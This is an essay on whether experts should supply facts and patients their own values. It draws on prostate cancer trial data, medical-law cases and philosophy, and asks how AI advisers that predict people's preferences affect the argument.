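# The Fact-Value Division of Labor Between Expert Advisers and the People They Advise

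## The argument that experts know the facts and people know their own values

In the fact-value division of labor, an expert adviser supplies the facts, and the person seeking advice supplies the values and makes the decision. Doctors and lawyers in Britain and the United States work under rules that follow this pattern. The usual defense of it is based on what each party knows. A surgeon knows more than her patient about tumors, and the patient knows more than the surgeon about what matters to him, so she should tell him what she knows and leave the choice to him. People find this argument so natural that they rarely set out its steps. The steps are worth examining because AI systems have begun to predict what individual people want, and a change in who knows what could undermine the argument.

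### A man of 66 with early prostate cancer

Suppose a man of 66 learns that he has a small cancer inside his prostate gland. He can have a surgeon remove the prostate. Or he can keep it and go for regular blood tests, on the understanding that he will get treatment if the cancer seems to be growing. (Radiotherapy is a third possibility, left out here to keep the example simple.)

The best evidence on how men fare under each course comes from a British trial, ProtecT. Its researchers tested 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 for prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein whose level tends to rise with prostate cancer. They then randomly assigned 1,643 men with localized cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) followed these men for a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues,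 2023) tracks their side effects through year 12, using yearly questionnaires.

| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer, 15 years | 3.1% | 2.2% | Hamdy and colleagues |
| The same, men aged 65 and over | 5.9% | 3.0% | Hamdy and colleagues |
| Spread of the cancer to other parts of the body, 15 years | 9.4% | 4.7% | Hamdy and colleagues |
| Daily pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | Donovan and colleagues |
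| The same, men aged 65 and over | 7–12% | 23–27% | Donovan and colleagues |
| Erections firm enough for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% | Donovan and colleagues |
| Urinating at least twice a night, year 12 | 47% | 34% | Donovan and colleagues |

About 3% of the men in each group died of prostate cancer, and the difference in deaths across the whole trial is small enough to be due to chance. Surgery halved the rate at which the cancer spread but roughly doubled the share of men wearing incontinence pads. Its effect on erections was mostly that men lost them sooner, since by year 12 only 13 to 17% of the men in any group could still have intercourse. Most of the men assigned to monitoring (61%) eventually had surgery or radiotherapy anyway. Hamdy and colleagues suspect that some of them did so out of anxiety, without any sign that the cancer had progressed.

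Our man's age, 66, gives him a further reason to hesitate. Among men of 65 and over, 12 of the 205 on monitoring died of prostate cancer, against 6 of the 200 assigned to surgery. The difference seems to favor surgery, but it rests on very few deaths, two other trials showed no such effect of age, and Hamdy and colleagues ask readers to treat the finding with caution.

What should he do? A crude calculation helps to show where the facts run out. Take only two of the outcomes, spread of the cancer and daily pads. Out of every 100 men, surgery spares about 5 from spread and by year 12 leaves some 13 to 15 more in pads. On those two counts alone, surgery is the better choice for a man who thinks spread of the cancer at least three times as bad as needing pads, and monitoring is the better choice for a man who thinks it only twice as bad. Decision theorists would write the general form as

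value of an option = *p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + …

where each *p* is the chance of some outcome under that option and each *w* is how good or bad the outcome would be for this man. The trial gives him estimates of the *p*s. It gives him none of the *w*s, and another fifteen years of follow-up would not supply them. Donovan and colleagues built this into their method. They declined to set any threshold for how large a difference in symptoms counts as important, on the ground that leakage bothers one man far more than another, depending on his age, his work and his social life.

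Researchers are still revising the *p*s. ProtecT recruited its men before doctors used modern MRI scans to find and grade these tumors, and the 2026 review *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* warns against applying its figures directly to men who now have confirmed low-risk disease. Another 2026 paper, *Long‐term outcomes of cribriform‐positive and cribriform‐negative prostate cancer treated with radical prostatectomy*, reports that the extra risk of spread under monitoring fell mostly on the 13% of men whose tumors showed a particular pattern under the microscope. *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* (2026) describes 2,155 men under structured surveillance. Within ten years, the cancer spread in 1.4% of them and killed 0.1%. With those odds most men would choose monitoring, and doctors generally prefer it for suitable low-risk patients. So facts can nearly settle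 a choice when they are lopsided enough that almost any sensible weighing gives the same answer. The rest of the discussion assumes that our man's cancer is one for which the ProtecT figures are a fair guide and both courses remain reasonable.

### Six terms

A person's *values* are what matters to them and how much, including how they weigh one good against another. A *preference* is a ranking of particular options, and it depends on beliefs about the facts as well as on values. Our man, for example, may prefer surgery because he believes that monitoring will probably kill him. If he sees the 15-year results, he may well switch to monitoring, though he cares about the same things as before. An adviser who corrects a false belief can therefore change a person's preference without changing their values.

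*Deference* means leaving a decision to someone, or acting on their decision, even when one would have chosen differently for them. It is visible only when the two disagree, as when the surgeon would operate but the man chooses monitoring, and she arranges the blood tests. *Informed consent* is the rule that a doctor may treat a patient only after telling him the relevant facts and getting his agreement. The rule applies to patients with *capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision. Law and ethics require capacity before a choice is binding.

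*Paternalism* means overriding or bypassing a person's decision for that person's own good, with or without force. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Emanuel and Emanuel describe a paternalistic doctor who gives the patient selected information to encourage him to agree to what the doctor already thinks best. For example, a surgeon might talk at length about the risk of cancer spreading but deliberately leave out the risk of needing incontinence pads after surgery.

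### The argument in five premises

The case for the division of labor, written out in full, goes like this:

1. A choice is good for a person when it fits both the facts and that person's values.
2. The expert knows the facts better than the person does.
3. The person knows their own values better than any adviser does.
4. The expert can tell the person the facts more easily than the person can tell the expert their values.
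5. Whoever can best combine the facts and the values should decide.

Therefore the expert should inform and the person should decide.

Premise 1 assumes a view about what makes a choice good for someone. On this view, our man can choose badly by acting on a false belief about his cancer or, even with every fact correct, by following someone else's weighing of long life against continence. Not everyone accepts this view. A doctor who believes that the longest life is best for every patient, whatever the patient thinks, doesn't need the man's values to decide what is best for him. The paternalistic doctor whom Emanuel and Emanuel describe similarly assumes that doctor and patient share objective standards for what is best.

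Premise 2 is the least controversial, provided "the facts" means the medical facts. The man knows some facts that the surgeon doesn't, such as whether he lives alone and how he sleeps, but he can tell the surgeon those in a minute or two.

Premise 3 only compares the man with his advisers. It can be true even if he is thoroughly muddled about what he wants, as long as the surgeon is more muddled about it. Some versions of the division of labor require more. Emanuel and Emanuel point out that a doctor who merely hands over information and awaits instructions treats the patient's values as already well defined and known to the patient. They reject this assumption, and the argument above does not need it.

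People who use the argument usually leave out the remaining premises, 4 and 5. The first three establish only that a good choice depends on both facts and values, and that the surgeon knows more about the facts and the man more about his values. They should evidently pool what they know, but they can do so in two ways. The surgeon can tell the man about the trial and let him choose, or the man can tell the surgeon how he feels about pads, sex and dying and let her choose for him. The first three premises give no reason to prefer the first procedure to the second, which is ordinary in other fields. An investor, for example, answers a questionnaire about how much risk she can tolerate, and a fund manager then picks the shares.

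The gap appears in the medical literature. Emanuel and Emanuel quote two statements from 1990 of what they call the fact-value "division of labor". Dan Brock and Steven Wartman say that doctors bring training and knowledge of the available treatments, that patients bring knowledge of their own aims and values, and that selecting the best treatment takes both contributions. This statement contains premises 1 to 3 but does not specify who should select the treatment. David Eddy concludes that the patient's preferences should determine the decision: "What matters is what Mrs. Smith thinks." But her preferences would also determine the decision if a doctor asked her about them and then picked the treatment that suited them best. The conclusion that Mrs. Smith should make the choice herself requires a further premise, that she is better placed to understand the doctor's facts than the doctor is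 to understand her values.

There is a fair case that less is lost when the patient learns the surgeon's numbers, even imperfectly, than when he tries to explain his values to her. The facts that bear on his choice fit in a short table, and because they are the same for many thousands of men, a research team can write them up once for everybody. His values are his alone, and nobody has written them down. He may know them chiefly as reactions to definite prospects. He can picture himself wearing pads at choir practice and know that he would hate it, without being able to say how many percentage points of risk he would accept to avoid it. A good deal of this will be lost if he tries to put it into words for the surgeon.

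But premise 4 is a claim about relative difficulty, and it does not always hold. Some facts take years of training to grasp, and some people want something very simple. A patient might say only that she wants to live as long as possible, when her options are five drug combinations that differ in ways only an oncologist could follow. It is then much easier for her to tell the oncologist what she values than for the oncologist to explain the facts to her, so the argument implies that the oncologist should choose. Those who rely on the argument tend to speak, wrongly, as if it favored the patient in every case.

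Premise 5 probably goes unstated because it sounds like a platitude, but it is the step that takes the argument from who knows what to who should decide. It gives the man the decision because of his competence, so it would take the decision away if someone else proved more competent. Many people would object that the choice is his because the body is his. That gives him a right to decide, which needs no premise about knowledge. As long as the man is the person best placed to combine the facts with his values, both grounds give the same answer, and no one has had to say which one they rely on.

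The legal notion of capacity only partly fits premise 5. A man with advanced dementia can't combine facts with values, so someone else must decide for him, as the premise implies. But if a patient can understand and weigh the decision, doctors and judges don't ask whether his wife, who has known him for forty years and could read the same table, would weigh it better.

### From Mill to the courts

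A famous source for the claim about self-knowledge is *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill argued that society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, partly because, about their own feelings and circumstances, "the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowledge immeasurably ..." anyone else's. He added that outsiders who interfere rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, and that they are likely to misapply even correct ones to the individual. Mill's claim is premise 3, applied to legislators and neighbors instead of doctors.

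Mill also came close to describing the whole division of labor in an example about a bridge. If a man starts to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, the bystander should warn him and then let him cross if he chooses, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think, which is close to requiring that a person have the capacity to decide.

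Medicine was slow to adopt the idea. According to Emanuel and Emanuel, American courts before the 1970s judged what a doctor had to disclose by a physician-based standard. That changed in 1972, when a federal appeals court held in *Canterbury v. Spence* that it is "the prerogative of the patient, not the physician" to determine where the patient's interests lie, and that the patient needs to know the alternatives and their hazards to do so.

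Robert Veatch, an American bioethicist, took the reasoning about as far as it will go in *Patient, Heal Thyself* (2009). Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, finds two separate reasons in Veatch's rejection of the slogan "Doctor knows best". One is that competent patients have a right to decide. The other is that doctors hardly ever know what is best for a patient, and here Veatch offers a dilemma. If the doctor aims only at the patient's medical good, she is aiming at something that a rational patient does not want to maximize, because he has other uses for his time, money and peace of mind. If she aims at his good as a whole, she has strayed into spiritual, legal and financial matters for which no one trained her. Nor does it help to stay strictly within medicine, since prolonging life, curing disease and relieving suffering can pull against one another, and skill in medicine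 is not skill in trading them off for somebody else. Our man's choice is an example: every row of the table above is a medical outcome, and a surgeon who knew the table by heart would still not know which column was his. (Groll thinks that Veatch exaggerates the doctor's ignorance.)

The leading British statement of this argument is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers face a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, because the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small. The shoulders did stick, the baby went short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes, and he has cerebral palsy. The Scottish courts had rejected Montgomery's claim by asking whether a responsible body of doctors would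 also have kept quiet, a test that treats disclosure as a matter of professional skill.

The UK Supreme Court ruled that this was the wrong question. The judges said that doctors should assess how large a risk is, but the patient should decide whether to run it, and any adult of sound mind may choose among the treatments on offer or refuse them all. A doctor must therefore take reasonable care to tell the patient about any risk that a reasonable person in her position would find significant, or that the doctor should realize she in particular would. The judges added that percentages alone cannot show whether a risk is significant. They cited an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye, for whom a risk to the other eye meant more than it would to most people. This duty is awkward for premise 4, because a doctor cannot recite every fact and must already know something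 of the patient's values to pick out the facts that matter to her.

Another detail in *Montgomery* seems to count against the argument from knowledge, because the obstetrician correctly predicted what her patient would choose and used that prediction as a reason not to ask. She testified that if she had raised the risk, Montgomery "would have no doubt requested a caesarean section", and that she avoided the subject with diabetic patients because she thought caesareans were not in the mothers' interests. The judges relied on her prediction to conclude that Montgomery would probably have had the operation and that her son would have been unharmed. A defender of the argument can answer that the obstetrician misjudged her patient's values despite predicting her choice. Lady Hale, in a separate opinion, did suspect that the obstetrician's talk of maternal interests reflected a personal belief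 in the merits of natural birth. But in deciding the case, the judges spoke of what the patient was entitled to and of respect for her dignity, and did not compare the two women's insight.

Lawyers draw the line in a slightly different place. Under Model Rule 1.2(a), whose text appears in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and must consult the client about the means. The commentary on the Massachusetts version, *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2*, gives the client "ultimate authority" over the purposes of the representation, within the limits of the law and the lawyer's professional duties. Up to a point, clients state their goals and let the expert choose how to reach them, as our man could have done with his surgeon. One exception is the decision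 to settle, which the rule reserves for the client even though it might seem to be a question of means, presumably because people differ in how they weigh a certain sum now against an uncertain one later. A choice between surgery and monitoring involves the same kind of trade.

### An adviser that knows both

Mill, Veatch and the courts all had human advisers in mind, who usually see only a small part of a person's life. Suppose instead that the man's adviser is an AI system that has the ProtecT results, the later work on them, and years of his messages, purchases and past decisions to learn from. Suppose also that it can estimate how he would weigh wearing pads against the spread of his cancer better than he can. Premise 3 is then false of him, because an adviser does know his values better than he does. Premise 4 also fails. It depended on how much a man fails to convey when he tries to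 explain himself to a surgeon in half an hour, and he doesn't need to explain himself to a system that has already worked out the weights.

It matters that the two premises fail together. The man's wife might know his values better than he does, but she too would have to learn the facts from the surgeon. A surgeon who questioned him for a week might overcome the difficulty of communication and still understand him less well than he understands himself. The AI system would have both the facts and the knowledge of his values, and under premise 5 the decision belongs to whoever can best combine them. The man should then defer to the AI system for the same reason that the surgeon was supposed to defer to him. If he should not defer, something other than knowledge must entitle him to decide.

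## Whether facts and values can be handled by different people

According to premise 1, a good choice fits both the facts and the person's values. According to premise 2, the expert knows the facts better. Both premises depend on someone being able to tell facts from values. "Surgery halves the rate at which the cancer spreads" looks like a fact. "The risk of spread is small" is harder to classify, and doctors often say things like that.

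### Four kinds of doctor

Emanuel and Emanuel compare the paternalistic doctor with three other ideal types. The four differ mainly in what they assume about the patient's values. The *informative* doctor assumes that the patient's values are fixed and known to him, so she gives him all the relevant facts and carries out whatever he chooses. The *interpretive* doctor assumes that his values are half-formed and may conflict, so she acts as a counselor who helps him find out what they are. The *deliberative* doctor argues with him, as a friend or teacher might, about which health-related values are worth having, but she goes no further than persuasion.

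Emanuel and Emanuel imagine how different kinds of doctors would talk to a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who is recently divorced and newly back at work. The informative doctor recites survival and recurrence rates and offers to answer questions. The interpretive doctor tells her that she seems torn between fighting the cancer and rebuilding her life, and suggests that radiotherapy fits her wishes but chemotherapy doesn't. The deliberative doctor urges her to join a trial of chemotherapy, partly to help women who get the disease later.

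Only the informative doctor needs facts and values to be cleanly separated and the patient to know their values already. The paternalistic doctor does not rely on the patient's own values, while the interpretive doctor helps clarify them and the deliberative doctor helps shape them. These last two still leave the decision to the patient, so letting the patient decide does not require the doctor to keep out of questions of value. Emanuel and Emanuel take this position and prefer the deliberative doctor, because people are often unsure what they want and because we already expect doctors to press smokers to quit.

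They also describe the objections critics can raise to each doctor. An interpretive doctor who is short of time may impose her own values while believing she is spelling out the patient's. A deliberative doctor has no special knowledge of how health ranks against everything else in a life, as the speech about the trial illustrates. It is hard to see how an oncologist's training would equip her to judge how much a newly divorced legal aide owes to future patients.

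### A man who would rather die than lose a toe

Groll offers a more careful way to sort questions of fact from questions of value. His example is Horace Johnson, a forty-year-old diabetic with gangrene in his little toe. His doctor, Dr. Garcia, concludes that she cannot save the toe and that he may die unless it is amputated. Johnson refuses. A psychiatrist finds him eccentric but not mentally ill, so the decision is Johnson's. His reason for refusing determines what he and Garcia disagree about.

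Suppose Johnson thinks that amputation doesn't work and that he will recover without it. He and Garcia both want him free of gangrene and disagree only about how to get there. Groll calls this a means-end disagreement. Medicine can settle it, because researchers have measured how patients fare after amputation and physiologists can explain the results. Medicine can also settle the matter if Johnson proposes to cure himself with raw vegetables. Probably no one has run that trial, but someone could, and what doctors already know about gangrene and vegetables makes the result easy to predict.

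Now suppose that Johnson would simply rather die with ten toes than live with nine. He may accept everything Garcia tells him about gangrene, but they disagree about ends, and no study could show him that the longer life is better. Research can show what serves a given end or what people tend to care about, but Groll argues that it cannot directly show what matters in life.

A religious refusal is harder to classify. If Johnson believes that God generally cures gangrene like his, doctors have no theory of divine healing with which to dispute this, but they can count how many such patients recover without surgery. If he believes only that God will cure *him*, figures about other people don't bear on the belief. The only way to test it is to wait, and the result would come too late to help anyone decide about surgery.

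| | Medicine can settle it | Medicine cannot settle it in time to help |
|---|---|---|
| **Disagreement about means** | "Amputation doesn't work"; "raw vegetables will cure me"; "God generally cures this" | "God will cure me" |
| **Disagreement about ends** | No cases | "Better to die with ten toes than live with nine" |

The top right-hand cell is a small problem for premise 2. Whether God will cure Johnson is a question of fact, but Garcia's training gives her no special authority on it. The premise therefore has to be limited to facts that medicine can assess.

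Disagreements about ends can also be mistaken for disagreements about means. Groll describes a patient who feels that she is a legless person in a body with legs and asks a surgeon to remove one. The surgeon says he only wants her to be as healthy as possible, physically and psychologically, and she says she wants the same. They mean different things by "healthy", though they seem to disagree about technique. A surgeon who treated the disagreement as technical would be settling a question of value without noticing.

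Groll uses these distinctions against Veatch's claim that doctors hardly ever know what is best for a patient. Many disagreements are about means, and there the doctor often does know best. Once a patient has decided that he wants to play the trumpet again, the doctor can tell him which treatment is most likely to let him. Where the disagreement is about ends, Groll grants that doctors have no special expertise, but it doesn't follow that they don't know the answer. Garcia can see that dying to keep a little toe is a bad choice, though she knows this as a sensible person, as nearly anyone could, and not as a doctor.

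If Veatch is right, Johnson's doctor should help him pursue his own idea of his interests, even if it is mistaken. Groll would let her argue with Johnson, or ask his family or priest to do so, as long as she doesn't present her opinion as a medical finding. Groll agrees with Veatch that she may not operate against Johnson's will.

Groll is surely right that a person can know something without being an expert on it. But Garcia accepts Johnson's account of his values and claims that they are bad values to have. Premise 1 gives her no ground for that claim, since his choice fits both the facts and his values. Anyone as confident about the toe as Groll is must therefore amend premise 1, perhaps by adding that the values have to fall within a reasonable range.

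The amendment would change little for most patients. Although almost everyone can see that a toe isn't worth dying for, almost no one can tell just by being sensible whether a lower chance that prostate cancer will spread is worth a higher chance of needing incontinence pads. Veatch's skepticism looks about right for the man's choice between surgery and monitoring.

### Values inside the expert's facts

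Premise 2 faces more problems when the expert has to communicate the facts. Researchers can establish how often surgery leaves men incontinent, but the surgeon still has to choose which findings to mention, judge how reliable they are, and put them into words.

Advisers have to choose which findings to report. The informative doctor in Emanuel and Emanuel's example is supposed to supply all the relevant facts, but he tells the woman with breast cancer nothing about the side effects of chemotherapy. Their paternalistic doctor does mention side effects, though only to assure her that they are worth it. Designers can build a similar selection into a machine. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life and ignored its quality. The review calls this "machine paternalism", and the charge extends to any system that ranks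 treatments, because every ranking needs a criterion. It adds that a fairly simple remedy may be for doctors to find out what the system is designed to achieve, tell the patient, and ask what matters to him.

Judging how firm a finding is also involves values. The patient is over 65, and the difference in deaths that the ProtecT trial found among men of that age may be due to chance. If the surgeon mentions it and it isn't real, he may have an operation he didn't need, but if she leaves out a real difference, he may die of a cancer she could have removed. How strong the evidence must be before she mentions it depends on which mistake would be worse, and that depends partly on how he feels about wearing incontinence pads and about dying.

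People also choose differently depending on how a fact is worded. In the same trial, the cancer spread in 9.4% of the monitored men or, equivalently, did not spread in 90.6%. *CogBias* (2026) lists medical decisions among the areas where researchers have documented this effect extensively. Language models show the same effect. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 high-stakes decisions, giving the odds once as a chance of success and once as the matching chance of failure. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of comparisons. Reversals from yes to no were rare, at 0.6%. Usually one wording produced a definite answer and the other produced "uncertain", and the failure wording mostly made the advice more negative. The rate of change ranged from 22% to 63% across models and was highest for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested.

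A single word can have a similar effect. Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*, asked 1,340 Australian men aged 50 or over to imagine that a biopsy had found a low-risk "cancer", "neoplasm" or "lesion" of the prostate. Among those who read only a brief description of the options, 16.5% of the "cancer" group wanted surgery or radiotherapy, compared with 12.6% for "neoplasm" and 14.3% for "lesion", differences that could easily be due to chance. The effect was clearer among 1,435 women who answered the same question about a male partner, with 27.4% favoring surgery or radiotherapy for a "cancer" and 15.8% for a "lesion".

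Bell and colleagues propose that doctors say "neoplasm" because the word may support conservative choices and reduce overtreatment. UCLA Health's *Should lowest-risk prostate ‘cancer’ still be called cancer?* reports that a growing number of experts think the word "cancer" does more harm than good for the lowest-risk disease. These may be good reasons, but they concern the word's effect on patients, which a pathologist cannot check under a microscope. A doctor who picks a word because it makes men more likely to choose monitoring is being a little paternalistic, but a doctor who says "cancer" may be pushing them away from monitoring.

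The word "futile" contains even more hidden value judgments. In 2012, *Patients and Doctors* reported that Texas law let doctors refuse a treatment that a family demanded if it was extremely unlikely to succeed or would sustain a life of very low quality, with a hospital committee ruling on disputes. A doctor can estimate a one-in-a-hundred chance of success from the records of earlier patients, but she can't determine from them that the chance isn't worth taking, or that a life is too poor in quality to be worth prolonging.

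One might conclude from examples like these that no adviser can give only the facts. A doctor deciding what to say draws on biology, how earlier patients fared, her sense of what the illness means to this patient, and ethics. In a real consultation she can't separate these. If so, all clinical practice is somewhat paternalistic, and patients have to rely on trust in their doctors as well as on the information they are given.

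### Language models told what the patient wants

Facts and values are most mixed when an adviser makes a recommendation instead of only giving information. A recommendation depends on both how likely the outcomes are and how much each one matters. If the patient hasn't said how much each one matters, that judgment has to come from somewhere else.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how four language models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) respond to patients' stated values. It used two cases drawn from the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case came in thirteen versions. One stated no preferences, and each of the others added a remark from the patient,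 such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or that he would accept higher risks for a chance of a better outcome. Each model saw every version once, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model recommended a course of action and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

When the patient stated no preferences, GPT-5.2 gave its advice an average rating of 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 3.0, and the other two models 2.0. When the patient stated a preference, the ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13 to 27% of the four-point range. Basu had predicted which way the advice should move for eight of the twelve remarks.

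| Model | Rating with no preferences stated | Average shift, as a share of four points | Moves in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27% | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13% | 5 of 8 |

All four models reported acknowledging the patient's values every time, even when their ratings didn't change, so such a report is poor evidence that the values made any difference. In a further 78 trials, Basu tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to do better on the heart case. Making the model score each option against the patient's values raised its correct shifts from four of eight to five, as did making it disclose its own default leanings. Asking it to start by listing the patient's values made its shifts slightly smaller. None of the six prompts had a statistically significant effect.

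Basu concludes that the models respond too little to what patients want. The evidence for that is thin, since it comes from two cases, one run of each version, and ratings that the models gave themselves. It is also unclear how far the ratings should have moved. A man with chest discomfort who prefers natural remedies probably still needs someone to look at his heart. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so their ratings could fall by only one point, and four of their five misses were failures to become less aggressive. When the patient asked for the longest possible life whatever the burden, both models' ratings rose by two points. The two models responded strongly to some values and hardly at all to others, a difference that is lost when the results are averaged.

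The differences in the first column of the table may not reflect different values, although Basu calls these ratings the models' "default value orientation". GPT-5.2 might advise more aggressive care because it estimates the danger to be greater, because it puts more weight on averting the danger, or because it uses the scale differently. No one can tell which from the recommendation alone, and the same is true when a human doctor says "I'd have the operation".

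In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the weights. They wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that served different values, and gave them to 25 American doctors and twelve models. The doctors often disagreed, and in 24 of the dilemmas neither option was chosen by more than 70% of them. Most of the models gave the same answer nearly every time, even where the doctors were divided. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight each adviser gave to the patient's wishes, relative to the patient's welfare, the avoidance of harm, and fairness. The doctors as a group gave 43.7% of the weight to the patient's wishes, while four models, including GPT-5.2, gave between 6 and 13%. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on how reviewers labeled the options, but the models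 that differed most from the doctors mostly still did when other doctors relabeled them.

A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, and Veatch thought patients should seek out doctors who share their deepest values. The doctor's priorities would still influence her advice, but they would be roughly the same as the patient's. When one AI model advises a million people, it applies the same default priorities to all of them unless they can get it to use their own.

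### A rough separation

A defender of the division of labor can concede nearly all of this and reply that the division requires only a workable separation of facts from values, not a clean one. Even the claim that clinical reasoning is too tangled for anyone to separate the two starts from a list in which ethics and the results in earlier patients are separate ingredients.

The experiments give this reply some support. Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect of wording simply by stating the chance of success and the chance of failure together. Three of the models then changed their advice in 6.7% of comparisons, down from 34.2%. That lower rate is about how often the models' advice changed when they were given the identical question twice. Telling the models to look past the wording lowered the rate only to 22.8%. Bell and colleagues saw something similar in people. They gave half the participants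 charts showing how often each option led to spread of the cancer or to problems with erections, bladder or bowels. Among the women who saw the charts, the word "lesion" no longer had its effect, with 18.5% favoring surgery or radiotherapy for a lesion and 17.1% for a cancer.

But stating both probabilities works because the two statements are equivalent, and the surgeon has no comparable way to avoid choosing which outcomes to mention. He can't list everything that has ever happened to a man after prostate surgery, and a list that long would be useless to the patient anyway. Someone has to select the outcomes and decide how much doubt disqualifies a finding.

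So premise 2 holds in a narrower form. Given a list of outcomes and a standard of evidence, the surgeon knows far better than the patient how likely each outcome is. That is a good reason for him to get his figures from her, but not to let her settle the list or the standard by herself, since both depend on what he cares about. Premise 1 also holds, except in cases like the toe.

The surgeon must learn something about the man before she can tell him what he needs to know, as the duty of disclosure in *Montgomery* already implied. Her role therefore can't be purely informative, and she can't follow the order David Eddy recommended, in which the facts come first and the patient's preferences second. This weakens Premise 4, because the man now has to explain something about himself whichever of them decides. An adviser who already understood his values would also inform him better, even if the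 decision remained entirely his.

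## How well people know their own values

According to premise 3, a person knows their own values better than any adviser does. Few people would think of testing this. But "knowing your values" can mean several things, and people are far better at some of them than at others. Our man of 66, who has to choose between surgery and monitoring, might

1. know what he would choose today;
2. be able to put his priorities into words, for example that staying dry matters more to him than sex but less than five more years of life;
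3. foresee how satisfied he will be, whether with a life in incontinence pads or with a cancer still inside him;
4. know which choice he would endorse once he had the facts and had thought about them properly.

A cancer patient may know his own values in some ways and not in others. Suppose he says "take it out" as soon as he hears the word "cancer", and would say the same tomorrow. He knows what he would choose, but if the surgeon asks why, he may say that he wants to live as long as possible, which is hard to reconcile with his forty years of smoking. Or he may describe his priorities clearly and choose monitoring over surgery because he dreads wearing incontinence pads at choir practice, when in fact he would have stopped noticing them within a few months. Or he may be right about how much the pads would bother him and still decide, after a week of thinking, that he had given too much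 weight to his comfort and too little to seeing his granddaughter grow up.

The choice a person would endorse after reflection is probably the best guide to their values. It is also the hardest to study, because nobody can observe what a patient would think after unlimited reflection. Most of the evidence concerns the other three.

### Putting priorities into words

Gambles are convenient for comparing what people say they want with what they choose, because researchers can make up as many similar ones as they need. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would pick lotteries for them. They could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote, and they could earn a bonus that might depend on what the agent picked. Finally, they made 13 new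 choices themselves. Ellis and Huang had two copies of a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, predict each subject's new choices. One copy received the subject's earlier choices, and the other received only the written instructions.

The copy given the subject's earlier choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy given the subject's written instructions was right 71% of the time. A copy given no information about the subject was right 65% of the time, presumably because most people turn down the same bad bets. The choices therefore improved accuracy by nine percentage points, and the instructions by six. Two earlier choices, provided they were not too easy, were as useful as everything the subject had written.

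The subjects' preferences could be put into words. Claude wrote instructions based on each subject's 13 choices, and a copy of Claude that followed them scored 73%. But people's own instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546, so people's lower scores may come partly from writing hastily rather than from not knowing their preferences. The main result held when Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, but instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's.

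The subjects also could not tell which kind of information served them better. The choices were the better guide for 46% of them, the instructions were better for 28%, and it made no difference for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked each subject to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom it mattered, 56% picked the better agent, which is not reliably better than chance.

People can also be wrong about their reasons. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary work emails and asked which of the two they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the other person, and whether they were routine. After 15 pairs, each participant ranked the four features, and on average they put urgency first. But urgency was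 unrelated to which emails they had picked, while effort correlated fairly strongly with their choices (0.60). Memory seems to have added to the error, since participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave right after a choice but in 66% of the accounts they gave at the end.

Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices from simple rules. A rule that weighted the features by people's own rankings was right 57.7% of the time, slightly worse than a rule that weighted all four equally (58.9%). A rule with weights taken from the choices was right 61.3% of the time. Lai and colleagues call the mismatch a complete inversion of preferences, which is a strong description given that the average ranks for urgency and effort were as close as 2.06 and 2.18. None of the rules did very well, since always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55.2% of the time. Each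 rule also applied one set of weights to everybody, so the result is better evidence about the group than about how well any one person knew their own values.

People's stated values fit their choices much better in breast surgery than with lotteries or drafted emails, which few people have thought hard about. *Which eligible breast conservation patients choose mastectomy* (2011) describes 125 women who could have either the whole breast removed or only the tumor. Almost all (98%) understood that they would live equally long either way. The 44 who chose mastectomy differed clearly from the others in how they rated removing the breast for peace of mind, avoiding radiation, and keeping the breast. In *Measuring decision quality*, a survey of 440 women who had faced the same decision, 89% had received a treatment that matched their stated goals. The 89% figure is probably too high, because a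 woman who has already lost a breast may describe her goals in a way that fits the surgery she had.

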